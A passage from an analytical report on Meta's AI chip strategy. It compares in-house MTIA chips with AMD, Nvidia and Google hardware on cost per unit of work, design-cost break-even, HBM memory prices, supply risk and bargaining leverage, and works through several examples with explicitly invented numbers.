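Meta might want a GPU with less memory because many of its recommendation models are too small to fill the standard GPU's 430 gigabytes of expensive HBM. A retrieval model of 50 to 100 gigabytes would fit easily on the smaller chip. The largest late-stage ranking models of the older kind, at 300 gigabytes, would fit on one standard GPU but need three of the smaller ones. The newest ranking models, with about 2 terabytes of tables, would need 14 of the smaller chips instead of five standard GPUs. Each extra chip adds communication, so the saving shrinks as models grow.

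The effect on speed depends on how AMD removes the memory. HBM comes in stacks, and each stack has its own connection to the processor. If AMD uses a third as many stacks, bandwidth falls along with capacity, which would slow the early-stage ranking models that bandwidth already limits. If it keeps all the stacks but puts fewer memory dies in each, it can preserve most of the bandwidth.

The AMD chip would have 144 gigabytes of HBM, less than any of the four MTIA chips that Meta announced in March. The smallest of these, MTIA 300, has 216 gigabytes. In this one respect, Meta would be buying a chip more specialised than those it designs, which makes it hard to distinguish clearly between bought chips and custom ones.

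Meta also influenced the system around the GPU by publishing Open Rack Wide, the rack standard on which AMD based Helios. 台灣產經新聞網's *從EPYC到Helios，AMD與Meta攜手擴展AI的未來* (2026), a text supplied by AMD, describes the two companies as aligning requirements and engineering decisions from the chip up to the software, in contrast to choosing finished components at the end of a development cycle. AMD has an interest in describing a sale as a collaboration, but the joint rack design and the custom GPU partly support that description. MTIA is not purely in-house, since Broadcom helps to design it.

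The clearest remaining difference between MTIA and Meta's custom MI450 is who pays for the general-purpose parts. AMD developed the MI450 for many buyers and is modifying it for Meta, and the chip runs ROCm, the software AMD provides for all its GPUs. ABI Research expects most of the improvements from the Meta project to carry over to other customers' workloads. Meta pays the full cost of MTIA's software, but it can change anything about MTIA, whereas it can only request changes to the MI450 because AMD controls the design.

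If the report is right, Meta will use some of the AMD GPUs for the kind of work it designed MTIA 300 to do. Those GPUs would compete with Meta's own chips at least as much as with Nvidia's.

### Google's TPUs and rented capacity

Google is a newer supplier. Tom's Hardware reported on 22 October 2026 that Meta was using Google's TPUs to serve AI in production. The TPUs use a new version of SGLang, a program for running finished models. This version works directly with PyTorch, the AI framework Meta created, whereas SGLang previously needed Google's framework, JAX, to run on TPUs. Most PyTorch models now need little or no rewriting, which makes it easier for Meta to add this supplier. But "in production" could mean a few racks or a few hundred, so it's unclear how much Meta relies on Google.

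Meta also rents computing capacity from cloud companies, which buy the chips and charge Meta to use them. The Next Web's *Meta and Broadcom extend their AI chip deal to 2029* (2026) lists CoreWeave and Nebius, two cloud companies that specialise in AI, among Meta's suppliers. It also lists custom processors that Meta designed with Arm. Renting gives Meta computing power without waiting for its own buildings, but the same chips can appear in both a chipmaker's sales and Meta's rental contracts.

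### How Meta is paying

In January 2026 Zuckerberg announced capital spending of up to $135 billion for the year. By October Meta had raised its guidance to between $135 billion and $145 billion, and it had spent $34.9 billion in the third quarter, 孙 (2026) reported in *AMD砸67亿入股Meta！首批Helios系统已安装测试*. Free cash flow, the money left after operating costs and capital spending, was negative $2.1 billion that quarter. The capital spending figures cover buildings, power equipment and networks as well as chips.

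To help pay for the build-out, Meta announced on 26 October that it would sell up to $95 billion of new stock. It then raised the maximum to $97.5 billion, with $37.5 billion to be sold immediately and up to $60 billion gradually from early 2027. Two of its chip suppliers pledged to buy some of the stock, Nvidia $3 billion and AMD $1 billion. Meta had said that these two and Broadcom planned to invest $5 billion in total, so Deutscher inferred that Broadcom would contribute the remaining $1 billion. According to TechSpot's *Meta gets $3 billion from Nvidia*, the three had initially only "indicated interest" in buying up to $5 billion.

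The suppliers' investments in Meta are too small to fund much of its spending on their products. Five billion dollars would cover about two weeks of Meta's capital spending at the 2026 rate, and AMD's $1 billion is at most a tenth of what the first gigawatt of its GPUs should cost. Meta also had other willing buyers for its shares, since according to Dina, investors asked for about five times as many common shares as it was offering.

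AMD's $1 billion investment will give it Meta shares, while Meta can earn AMD shares by buying GPUs. The investment doesn't increase the number of GPUs Meta has to buy. *AMD Bets $1 Billion On Meta* (Lilly, 2026) describes it as part of a wider collaboration that already included CPUs, networking and software.

### How to read the gigawatt figures

The table below sets the main orders beside Meta's commitment to MTIA and its reported target for total capacity.

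| | Quantity | Period | Firm part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | Millions | Several years, with no end date given | No minimum given |
| AMD GPUs | Up to 6 GW | Late 2026 to 2031 | First 1 GW |
| MTIA chips developed with Broadcom | More than 1 GW at first, with more to follow | To 2029 | Initial commitment of more than 1 GW |
| Meta's total capacity | 14 GW, up from 7 GW in 2026 | 2027 | None; an internal target |

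Meta has promised to buy only one of AMD's 6 gigawatts, and the full amount could take until 2031 to arrive. If exactly that gigawatt were in place by the end of 2027, AMD's new GPUs would account for 7% of Meta's 14-gigawatt computing target for that year, rather than the 43% that all 6 gigawatts would represent. Both percentages assume that the AMD figure and the target measure the same thing, which they may not.

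The 14-gigawatt target covers everything Meta has running at one time, including equipment it installed years ago. Orders cover only new equipment, and some of the GPUs that arrive in 2030 will replace older ones, so adding up several years of orders would overstate how large Meta's fleet will become.

The target is also less certain than the orders. It comes from the memo that Paul and colleagues described in July, and Meta has not confirmed it. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Meta to put its own AI chip into production in September* that Meta declined to comment on the specifics. Meta's stated plans also call for large growth. 孙 reported that the company was building four clusters of more than 1 gigawatt each and expected to nearly double its total capacity during 2026. If that total is the same as the memo's 7 gigawatts, Meta had a little over 3.5 gigawatts in 2025 and plans to roughly double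 its capacity twice in a row.

The second doubling would require accelerators for another 7 gigawatts, which would cost $70 billion to $117 billion at the $10 billion to $17 billion per gigawatt implied by the two estimates of the AMD deal. Meta could cover that with a budget as large as the one for 2026, though the upper end would leave little for buildings and power.

A gigawatt of chips is also an imprecise quantity. AMD's filing refers to a "gigawatt equivalent" of GPUs without defining the term. IT Brief UK interpreted the figure as the power consumption of full data-centre deployments, and noted that the companies had not disclosed the number of GPUs. A gigawatt could power about 700,000 MTIA 450 chips on their own, but only about 430,000 if it had to supply a whole site where the accelerators use 60% of the electricity.

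Meta's order from Nvidia is given in chips, so comparing it with the others requires guessing how much power each chip needs and how many "millions" means. If each GPU accounts for 2 kilowatts, including its share of the rest of the site, two million GPUs need 4 gigawatts. Seven million need 14 gigawatts, as much as Meta's entire target for 2027. Meta's announcement is consistent with either number, so no one can use it to calculate any supplier's market share.

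Adding the orders together could also count some hardware twice. Under the terms in AMD's filing, "authorized third parties" can buy GPUs for Meta's sole benefit, and these purchases count towards both the first gigawatt and the warrant. If a cloud company bought AMD GPUs on those terms and rented them to Meta, the GPUs would count in both the AMD order and Meta's rented capacity.

Finally, some chips do more computing than others with the same amount of power. By Meta's specifications, a gigawatt of MTIA 500 chips would have almost four times the peak 8-bit speed of a gigawatt of MTIA 300 chips. If a supplier's chips improve that quickly, they could do a growing share of Meta's AI work even as their share of its power falls.

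## Whether in-house chips give more performance for the money

Song's first argument for MTIA is that Meta's own chips do more work for each dollar the company spends. It rests on three premises:

1. Meta's work is narrow enough for its engineers to design a chip around it.
2. A chip without the features Meta doesn't need costs less per unit of work than a GPU.
3. Meta uses enough chips for the savings to repay the cost of designing them.

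Meta has published detailed evidence that a stripped-down chip can be cheaper to use. Most of that evidence concerns MTIA 200 and recommendation models, but the chips Meta is now building in large numbers have different memory and are mainly for other work.

### From a cost cut to work per dollar

For recommendation inference, the work in performance per TCO is the number of requests a system can handle while still answering 99% of them within the time limit. The comparison with a GPU is:

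relative performance per TCO = (MTIA work ÷ MTIA cost) ÷ (GPU work ÷ GPU cost)

If both systems do the same work, only the costs matter. MTIA 200 reduced TCO by an average of 44%, so work that costs $100 on GPUs costs $56 on MTIA 200:

100 ÷ 56 = 1.79

With a 44% reduction in total cost of ownership (TCO), Meta gets about 1.8 times the work per dollar. A 44% increase in performance per TCO would cut costs by only 31%.

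The 44% average saving covers models that Meta had already launched on MTIA 200. Meta had little reason to launch a model that ran more cheaply on a GPU, so the average leaves out the chip's worst cases. It is reasonable for Meta to keep those models on GPUs, but moving all of its recommendation work to MTIA 200 would have saved less than 44%. Coburn and colleagues also don't break down TCO, so outsiders can't tell whether it includes any of the chip's design cost.

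### What Meta measured on MTIA 200

A production server with 24 MTIA 200 chips performs about as well as one with eight GPUs, so it takes about three MTIA chips to match one GPU. Sharing the server's two CPUs, memory and network cards among 24 chips also lowers their cost per chip. But when all 24 chips run simple models at once, they compete for the host's memory bandwidth.

Meta compared MTIA servers with GPU servers on live traffic. Its software prepared a version of the same trained model for each kind of chip and split users' requests between the two kinds of server in the same data-centre regions. Engineers then compared advertising revenue, speed, error rates and prediction accuracy. Coburn and colleagues report that MTIA 200 met its response-time targets with comparable model quality, but they don't publish the revenue or accuracy figures. They also write that it "significantly reduces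 Perf/TCO", which must be a slip, since a reduction would mean less performance for the money.

The table below gives the reported efficiency figures for nine production models. Complexity is in millions of operations per sample, and both efficiency measures are relative to a GPU, which is set at 1. The last column converts performance per total cost of ownership (TCO) into the equivalent cost reduction.

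| Model | Complexity | Performance per TCO | Performance per watt | Equivalent cost cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC1 | 15 | 2.02 | 1.21 | 50% |
| LC2 | 50 | 1.52 | 0.91 | 34% |
| LC3 | 57 | 1.53 | 0.90 | 35% |
| LC4 | 91 | 1.68 | 1.01 | 40% |
| LC5 | 105 | 2.10 | 1.20 | 52% |
| HC1 | 480 | 1.80 | 1.06 | 44% |
| HC2 | 600 | 1.33 | 0.80 | 25% |
| HC3 | 940 | 1.70 | 1.02 | 41% |
| HC4 | 1,000 | 1.38 | 0.83 | 28% |

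MTIA 200 was cheaper than the GPU for all nine models. The simple average of the cost reductions is 39%, below the 44% that Meta reports for its launched models. The 44% figure may cover more models or give more weight to those that run on the most chips.

On average, MTIA 200 did almost exactly as much work per watt as the GPU, doing more on five models and less on four. Coburn and colleagues explain that GPU makers have spent much longer optimising for power, so an in-house chip can beat a GPU on cost more easily than on energy.

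The two measures also move together, with performance per TCO between 1.66 and 1.75 times performance per watt for every model, and usually very close to 1.67. This suggests that results differ between models almost entirely because of how fast each one runs, and that a watt of MTIA 200 capacity costs about 40% less over its life than a watt of GPU capacity. MTIA 200's advantage came from cheaper hardware rather than more efficient computation. A company that can't get enough electricity would therefore pay less for each gigawatt of capacity with such a chip, but wouldn't get more computation from the same power.

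Meta discovered some of the factors behind these results only after it had the chips. It had designed MTIA 200 to run at 1.1 gigahertz, but tests on about 3,000 chips showed that nearly all worked just as well at 1.35, which raised throughput by 5% to 20%. But the cheap LPDDR memory has no built-in error correction, and 24% of the 1,700 servers that engineers checked had memory errors. They considered tolerating the errors, since a recommendation is only a statistical guess, but decided that the risk to revenue was too high. Correcting the errors in the memory controller reduces throughput by 10% to 15%, and the published results already include this reduction.

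After the chip had been in production for six months, Meta also cut the power it reserved for each rack by nearly 40%. Its first estimate of power use had relied on models that engineers hadn't yet optimised for the chip.

MTIA 200's small size brought a surprising gain. The chip's advantage over GPUs was 5% to 90% larger in production than in tests that replayed recorded traffic. Meta has to keep spare capacity for busy periods, and small chips let it reserve that capacity in smaller pieces, so less of it sits idle the rest of the time. This supports the premise that a chip with less in it can cost less per unit of work, although the benefit comes from the chip's size rather than its custom design. Meta's new chips are much larger, so they may lose some of this benefit.

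### An advertising model that started at half the baseline

Engineers first tested one of Meta's five most important recommendation models on MTIA 200 around the start of 2024. The model brings in a significant share of advertising revenue. On that first test the chip delivered half the GPU's performance per TCO, so the same work would have cost Meta twice as much. Eight months later it delivered 1.8 times the GPU's figure, an improvement of 3.6 times on the same chip. (The model appears to be HC3 in the table, where the figure is 1.7.)

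During those months, the model's complexity rose from 140 million to 940 million operations per sample, and it needed two chips to hold its embedding tables. Engineers improved its performance in four ways.

Meta's engineers rewrote the calculation to suit the chip. For example, they combined several layers that used the same input into a single operation, which took up less of the chip's fast SRAM, and ran hundreds of small normalisation steps together instead of one by one.

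The model's developers wanted to triple one set of inputs, but the change was rejected because the data would no longer have fitted in SRAM and throughput would have fallen by 90%. Adding two layers elsewhere improved the model's predictions by a similar amount and kept the data in SRAM.

A third change delayed the step that copies a user's data for each advertisement under consideration. The early layers no longer needed the copies, so the delay raised throughput by 17%.

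Finally, they corrected the order in which the chip ran jobs. The chip sometimes started looking up data for a second request before finishing the first, which delayed the first answer. Combining the lookups into fewer jobs cut the response time for the slowest 1% of requests from 99 milliseconds to 86, and left room for more traffic under the 100-millisecond limit.

A GPU would probably not have needed some of this work, which took engineers' time and, in the case of the rejected inputs, limited what the model's developers could do. An eight-month effort makes sense for a model that earns a large share of Meta's revenue, but not for one that earns little. Complex models seem to need the most work. *Next Gen MTIA* (Maddury, Kansal and Wu, 2024) reports that simple models had an advantage on MTIA 200 from the start, while complex ones more than doubled their performance over four to six months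 of tuning.

Meta has automated part of the tuning with software that sets the batch size, selects which data to keep in SRAM and picks a version of each kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on the chip. For the main matrix layers, picking kernels this way is up to 1,000 times as fast as an exhaustive search, and the chosen kernels run within 5% of the best speed. Coburn and colleagues report that models tuned with this software matched or beat earlier ones tuned by hand, although they still consider it a challenge to support Meta's smaller models.

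### An unnamed GPU

All these results depend on which GPU Meta used for comparison, and Coburn and colleagues don't name it. XPU.pub's *Meta Bares MTIA Roadmap, Accelerates NPU Development* identifies the maker, Nvidia, but not the model.

The choice of GPU for comparison made a large difference for Meta's previous chip, MTIA 100. Patel and Wong (2023), in *Meta Custom Silicon*, reported that Meta seemed to have compared it with Nvidia's old Ampere GPUs. They concluded that it would have lower performance per watt than the newer Hopper and Lovelace GPUs in most workloads, but added that MTIA 100 was an old chip too.

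The GPU in the MTIA 200 comparison may have been an H100, a Hopper GPU. Meta used its Grand Teton server platform for both kinds of chip, and Ma and colleagues describe Grand Teton as Meta's server for the H100. If so, Meta compared MTIA 200 with a strong GPU of the same period. But Ma and colleagues also criticise Grand Teton for costing more than a standard H100 server, because Meta added switches and storage that its model teams hardly used. MTIA 200 might have compared less favourably with a standard GPU server.

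Meta is now choosing between its 2026 chips and Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin GPUs, and the MTIA 200 results can't show which give more performance for the money.

### What carries over to the new chips

MTIA 200 was cheap partly because it did not use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The new chips all need HBM, so Meta can no longer save money by omitting it, though it can still leave out circuits it doesn't need.

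An example with invented numbers shows how much the cost of HBM could matter. Suppose HBM makes up $30 of every $100 that a GPU costs over its life, and Meta has to pay the same for its own HBM. If Meta saves 44% on the other $70, the total falls to about $69. Meta then gets about 1.45 times the work per dollar, instead of the 1.8 times it would get by saving 44% on the full $100.

By designing its own chips, Meta avoids a GPU maker's profit margin but has to pay Broadcom and TSMC. *Meta’s MTIA Partnership With Broadcom Solidifies the Future of XPUs* (Burke, 2026) describes an agreement that covers several generations of chips, so Meta will keep paying Broadcom, though it hasn't said how much.

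Song gives the example of a chip that costs 30% more because it handles both training and inference. Leaving out training would cut its price by 23%, which supports the idea that leaving out features saves money. But cost doesn't seem to have been the only reason Meta cancelled Olympus, its planned chip for both jobs. Sherwood News cites a report that Meta dropped the chip after design problems, and Ma and colleagues write that its package was too ambitious and its software far from ready.

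The premise that Meta's work is narrow also fits recommendation better than generative AI. In March 2026, Li told a conference that "some of our workloads really are very customized to us", according to Bloomberg's *Meta Plans to Develop Custom Chips to Train Its AI Models* (2026). Her example was ranking and recommendation, where Meta has deployed the most custom chips. Song calls Arke (MTIA 450) Meta's main chip for general-purpose inference, and it has already run other companies' models as well as Meta's own. This suggests the chip is flexible, but it also means that Nvidia and AMD are designing for much the same work. Meta's remaining advantage is knowing its own plans. 杨 reported that Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research division, tells the chip designers what its future models will need.

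Hardware that suits one kind of work can be poor value for another. Meta bought a two-rack version of Nvidia's GB200 that had one GPU per CPU instead of the standard two, because recommendation models benefit from the extra CPU power and memory. Language models made little use of either. Ma and colleagues calculate that this version had a 14% higher total cost of ownership than the standard one, and they estimate that choosing it cost Meta billions of dollars. Meta would run the same risk with its own chips.

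In September 2026 Song nevertheless made a stronger claim for the new chips than Meta had made for MTIA 200. According to 杨, he said Meta's chips ran AI models more efficiently than the products Nvidia was then shipping, because Meta does so much of the engineering itself. 信報's *Meta:明年上半年將部署AI晶片Arke* reported this as an expectation that the new chips would beat Nvidia's in performance per watt and per dollar. This more cautious version fits the evidence better, because Meta had received its first Arke chips only two weeks earlier and published neither a price nor a GPU result to compare them with.

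MTIA 200 only matched the GPU it was compared with on performance per watt, so a clear win on that measure would be new. Nvidia will also have newer GPUs by the time Arke enters data centres in 2027. Meta's cost findings for MTIA 300 and AMD's MI350X are more recent, but they concern recommendation models.

### How long the chips stay useful

TCO spreads the purchase price over the years a chip is in service, so every estimate of savings includes a guess about how long the chip will be used. Song has put the useful life of Meta's chips at five years or more.

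Suppose a GPU costs $100 over five years, or $20 a year, and an MTIA chip that does the same work costs $56. Suppose also that $40 of the $56 goes on buying and installing the chip and the other $16 on running it, at $3.20 a year. (This split is invented.) If Meta's models outgrow the MTIA chip early while the GPU moves on to other work, the saving shrinks quickly:

| Useful life of the MTIA chip | Cost per year | Compared with the GPU |
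|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $11.20 | 44% cheaper |
| 3 years | $16.53 | 17% cheaper |
| 2 years | $23.20 | 16% dearer |

In this example, the MTIA chip has to stay useful for about two years and five months to break even. A GPU is a safer purchase because it can do more kinds of work and Meta could resell it.

MTIA 200's designers didn't expect it to run Meta's most complex models, but it handled more of them than they had planned for. Meta can also move an ageing chip to simpler models, though it may find fewer other uses for an inference chip built for language models.

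### Repaying the design cost

A professor at the University of Pennsylvania explained the economics to IT Brew (2025): Meta pays once to design a chip and build a team, and each additional chip then costs relatively little. The number of chips Meta needs to break even is

design cost ÷ saving per chip

where the saving is the cost of the GPU capacity that one chip replaces, minus the cost of the chip itself.

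Meta hasn't published its design cost or its saving per chip, so these figures are invented. Suppose that designing one generation, including its software, costs $1 billion, and that each chip costs $20,000 over its life and replaces GPU capacity that would have cost $25,000. Meta would then save $5,000 per chip and break even at 200,000 chips. The table shows how the break-even point changes if the saving is smaller or the design cost is larger. The last column gives the power the accelerators alone would draw if each used 1,400 watts, as MTIA 450 does.

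| Design cost | Saving per chip | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $5,000 | 200,000 | 0.28 GW |
| $1 billion | $1,000 | 1 million | 1.4 GW |
| $3.5 billion | $5,000 | 700,000 | 0.98 GW |
| $3.5 billion | $1,000 | 3.5 million | 4.9 GW |

If Meta deploys the more than 1 gigawatt of in-house chips it has committed to, a saving of $5,000 per chip would repay a $1 billion design cost more than three times over, but a saving of $1,000 per chip would not cover it.

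The larger design cost in the table reflects Meta's spending beyond its successful chips. Sending a finished design to the factory for a first test typically costs tens of millions of dollars, according to IT Brew, a small sum for Meta. But Meta paid more than $2.5 billion for Rivos and then cancelled Olympus, the chip that was meant to use its technology. The deal did bring Meta a team able to manage manufacturing and testing, which Ma and colleagues estimate might have cost $100 million a year or more to build from scratch. Meta also spent money on MTIA 100, which it decided not to use widely, Joshi reported. These costs matter for judging whether the programme as a whole has paid off, but not for deciding whether to continue MTIA 450, because cancelling it wouldn't recover them.

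Releasing a new chip every six months makes it harder to break even, because Meta has to recover each generation's design cost from fewer chips. In its March post, quoted in Constellation Research's *Meta launches new set of AI chips*, Meta said that its modular, reusable designs limit the resources each generation needs. It added that the chips' benefits "can offset" the cost of development, which is a weaker claim than saying that they do.

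Still, Meta appears to use enough chips to recover the cost of designing its own, provided they save a meaningful amount. The two estimates of AMD's deal put GPU prices at $10 billion to $17 billion per gigawatt. If MTIA did the same work for 10% less, Meta would save $1 billion to $1.7 billion per gigawatt, enough to cover the hypothetical $1 billion design. The uncertain part of Song's argument is therefore how much each new chip saves.

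### Bank of America's $8.5 billion

Bank of America estimated that Meta could save about $8.5 billion in 2027 by using its own chips, according to *Meta Can Save $8.5 Billion in 2027* (Duprey, 2026). The bank assumed that Meta would deploy 5 to 6 gigawatts of its own capacity that year for about $200 billion, that chips would make up 60% of the cost, and that custom chips would be about 40% cheaper than bought ones.

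Duprey writes that multiplying these assumptions gives the headline figure, but it doesn't:

$200 billion × 0.6 × 0.4 = $48 billion

The $48 billion would be the saving if every chip Meta installed were an MTIA chip. The $8.5 billion saving is about 18% of that, and 18% of 5 to 6 gigawatts is roughly 1 gigawatt. The bank therefore probably assumed that Meta would deploy about 1 gigawatt of MTIA, in line with Song's commitment, though Duprey's article omits this assumption.

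With that correction the estimate makes sense, but it depends heavily on the cost of a gigawatt, which the bank has revised sharply. In July its analyst Justin Post, who recommended buying Meta's shares, used the leaked memo about Meta's capacity to calculate a cost of about $22 billion per gigawatt. The bank had previously assumed $45 billion, according to Benzinga's *Meta's Stock Surges on Hidden AI Cost Breakthrough*. The September estimate implies $33 billion to $40 billion. Under the bank's other assumptions, 1 gigawatt of MTIA would save $5.3 billion if a gigawatt costs $22 billion and $10.8 billion if it costs $45 billion.

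The assumption that custom chips are 40% cheaper matters just as much. It is close to the saving Meta measured on MTIA 200, but that chip had no HBM. If the new chips were only 20% cheaper, the $8.5 billion saving would fall to about $4.3 billion. Duprey doesn't say whether the chips are cheaper for the same amount of work or for the same amount of power, and a cheaper chip that does less work saves less than the difference in price. The listed assumptions also leave out the cost of designing the chips.

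According to Duprey, Broadcom's Tan made a bolder claim to investors, that custom chips outperform GPUs at half the cost. That would mean more than twice the work per dollar. Only two of the nine models in Meta's own results, both simple, reached that level. Broadcom also has a financial interest in the claim because it makes money from custom chips.

*Meta Unveils Four Custom AI Chips* notes that Meta hasn't published a dollar figure of its own. When Li discussed second-quarter results, she said custom chips would help bring "better returns" on Meta's long-term investments. She also mentioned leverage over suppliers, which could save Meta money on the chips it buys. Even if Bank of America's figure of $8.5 billion is right, it is only about 4% of the $200 billion the bank expects Meta to spend on new capacity in 2027.

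## Supply, bargaining power and protection from price rises

Li's remark about leverage points to a saving that Meta could make without running any work on MTIA: a lower price for the GPUs it still buys. Song also told CNBC that MTIA provides "a little bit more leverage", along with a more diverse supply of chips and some insulation from price changes. These are separate claims, and each depends on something different:

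- MTIA diversifies supply if Meta could still get MTIA chips when Nvidia or AMD failed to deliver GPUs.
- It insulates Meta from a price rise if whatever makes GPUs dearer doesn't make MTIA equally dear.
- It gives Meta leverage if a GPU seller believes that Meta would move an order to MTIA, and would rather cut its price than lose the order.

### Who makes each chip

Meta designs MTIA with Broadcom's help, and TSMC makes the chips. Song would not specify which of the four chips Broadcom had worked on, according to Cherney (2026), in *Meta Plans 4 New In-House Chips for Data Center Eco-System*. TrendForce's *Meta's MTIA-3 AI Chip Reportedly Tipped for 2H26 Debut*, which relays supply-chain sources, adds GUC, a Taiwanese design-services company, and a 3-nanometre process. A copy of the same item on Longterm Wiki gives the packaging as TSMC's CoWoS-S, which joins processor dies and HBM stacks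 on a shared piece of silicon. (The sources use the names MTIA-2 and MTIA-3, which from their dates are probably MTIA 300 and MTIA 400.)

TSMC makes the processor dies for Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin GPUs and AMD's MI450, and packages them with versions of CoWoS. It also makes Google's TPUs, so a disaster that stopped its factories in Taiwan would cut off every kind of accelerator Meta uses. All these chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it.

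Designing its own chips removes one important supply risk for Meta, because no other company can buy MTIA chips. When Nvidia has more orders than GPUs, it decides which customers to serve first. Google's TPUs don't offer the same protection as MTIA, because Alphabet, Google's owner, gives priority to its own frontier AI work and then balances other internal and external demand, according to Statementdog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.

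| Problem | Effect on Meta's GPU supply | Effect on Meta's MTIA supply |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia or AMD favours other buyers | Fewer or later GPUs | None |
| A design flaw delays a GPU | Later GPUs | None |
| A design flaw delays an MTIA chip | None | Later chips |
| TSMC runs short of wafers or packaging | Fewer GPUs | Fewer chips |
| HBM makers can't meet demand | Fewer GPUs | Fewer chips |

In a shortage of wafers or memory, MTIA may even be the less secure source. Buyers of Nvidia's GPUs benefit from its place in the queue for parts, which Nvidia backs with large financial commitments. 박 (2026) reported in November, in *엔비디아도 못 피한 메모리값 급등…삼성·하이닉스 협상력 강화*, that Nvidia's commitments for supply and production capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, mainly because of multi-year memory contracts. The new total is more than two and a half times the most Meta expects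 to spend on all its infrastructure in 2026. Nvidia has also signed agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics for more capacity to make substrates, the small boards that carry packaged chips.

Meta has a weaker reputation with suppliers. Ma and colleagues report that it has often cancelled designs after awarding work on them, and that some suppliers now prefer to concentrate on chips for Amazon or Google. Larger orders may partly restore its reputation. Industry sources cited in *Meta, MediaTek, TSMC push AI chips to challenge Google* (Liu, 2026) say that Meta's purchases of AI chips for its data centres could soon catch up with Google's or Amazon's.

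### The memory shortage

HBM supply is the risk common to MTIA and GPUs that Meta has discussed most openly. Song told CNBC in March that the company was "absolutely worried about HBM supply" but believed it had secured enough for the chips it planned to deploy, according to TrendForce's *Meta's In-House AI Chip Push*. He would not say whether Meta had signed long-term contracts with memory makers, but the internal memo that Paul and colleagues described in July listed a multi-year agreement with Samsung for memory chips. Paul and colleagues did not specify whether those chips were HBM, and Meta's servers also need a lot of ordinary memory.

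The shortage has made memory much more expensive since then. HBM is a form of DRAM, the standard type of working memory. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites figures from the research firm Counterpoint showing that worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments rose only about 4%. These figures imply that the average price was about four and a half times what it had been a year earlier.

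HBM is likely to cost far more in 2027. In July, memory-industry sources said prices could more than double, partly because long-term agreements were tying up more of the world's DRAM capacity (Han, 2026, *HBM prices set to double in 2027*). By late September, the market research firm TrendForce expected the average price to rise 121% and the shortage to last through 2027 (박, 2026, *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*).

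Some of that increase comes from a shift towards HBM4, a newer and more expensive type, so the average price could rise faster than the price of any one product. However, *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (Hart, 2026) cites a Korean newspaper's report that the price of one product, a 36-gigabyte HBM4 stack, could itself more than double, from $600 to $1,300. At the start of December, CFi.CN's *HBM爆发驱动存储涨价 DRAM紧缺延续至2027年* (2026) still reported forecasts of tight DRAM supply through 2027, although TrendForce expected ordinary DRAM prices to rise more slowly early that year.

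Song's statement that Meta had enough HBM still looks plausible. In September he expected to deploy both MTIA 450 and MTIA 500 in 2027, so the shortage apparently hadn't forced Meta to drop either. But a contract that guarantees the quantity of memory doesn't necessarily fix its price.

Chip designers can also use less memory per chip. TrendForce expects them to consider stacks of eight memory dies instead of 12. The smaller stacks cost 10% to 20% more per gigabyte but allow the industry to build more accelerators from the same memory supply. Meta's custom AMD GPU already uses eight-die stacks. Ma and colleagues report that it has half as many stacks as the standard MI450, with eight dies in each instead of 12. That would give it a third of the standard chip's memory, which matches Shilov's report. The memory dies in one standard MI450 would be enough for three of Meta's version, although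 each of those has only half the computing silicon. Meta could also save memory on MTIA 500 by choosing the lower end of its planned range of 384 to 512 gigabytes.

### Which price rises MTIA avoids

An in-house chip protects Meta from increases in GPU sellers' profit margins, but not from increases in the cost of parts. MTIA 450's 288 gigabytes of HBM would take eight stacks of 36 gigabytes. At the prices Hart gives, the cost of that memory would rise from $4,800 to $10,400 per chip. A gigawatt could power roughly 700,000 accelerators if it powered nothing else, and the extra memory cost for that many would be $3.9 billion.

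GPUs need HBM too, so the comparison depends on how much of the increase their makers pass on. 박 reported that Nvidia can't easily raise prices on orders it has already agreed, and is absorbing the higher costs for now. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 74.9% in the quarter to October 2026, and it forecast 71% to 72% for the next quarter. It plans to charge more for new orders and bring the margin back to 72% to 73% in its 2028 financial year (which begins in early 2027). *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) also attributed the new pricing strategy to rising costs.

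Suppose, using invented prices, that an Nvidia GPU costs $10,000 to make and sells for $40,000, and that an in-house chip with the same memory costs Meta $20,000. The memory in each chip then rises in price by $5,600, and Nvidia prices new orders to earn a margin of 72.5%.

| Purchase | Old price | New price | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU already ordered at a fixed price | $40,000 | $40,000 | None |
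| GPU ordered after the rise | $40,000 | $56,700 | 42% |
| In-house chip | $20,000 | $25,600 | 28% |

A GPU order with a fixed price protects Meta best when memory prices rise, because Nvidia bears the increase. MTIA protects Meta better than a new GPU order does, because Meta pays for the more expensive memory without a large profit margin on top. This assumes that Broadcom passes on the cost without adding a percentage markup. Meta's contracts with Nvidia and Broadcom are secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of its supply has a fixed price. Still, Song's claim that MTIA partly insulates Meta seems right for the chips that Meta has yet to order.

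### How an unused chip can lower a price

The bargaining power MTIA gives Meta could save it money even on work that stays on GPUs. Suppose Nvidia would normally charge Meta $100 million for computing capacity that costs $25 million to make. Meta could do the same work on MTIA for $70 million, plus $10 million to move and tune the models, so it has no reason to pay more than $80 million for the GPUs. Nvidia would do better to charge just under that and make nearly $55 million than to lose the sale, and Meta would save a little over $20 million.

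Whether Nvidia would gain by offering a discount depends on how much work Meta could move to MTIA. Suppose Meta needs ten of these blocks and Nvidia has to charge the same price for each. If MTIA could take over two, Nvidia would earn $600 million by selling the other eight at full price, compared with about $550 million by discounting all ten. If MTIA could take over three, keeping the full price would earn only $525 million, so Nvidia would do better to discount the whole order.

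MTIA has less effect on the price Meta pays for GPUs when they do work that MTIA can't. According to TrendForce, Meta does not intend MTIA 400, 450 or 500 for training very large language models, so the chips give it little leverage when it buys GPUs for that purpose. They also add no leverage where AMD or Google could do the work more cheaply than MTIA, since Meta could already threaten to use the cheaper supplier.

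### Signs of leverage in the market

No one outside the companies knows what Meta pays for a GPU or what it would have paid without MTIA, so all the evidence on Meta's bargaining power is indirect.

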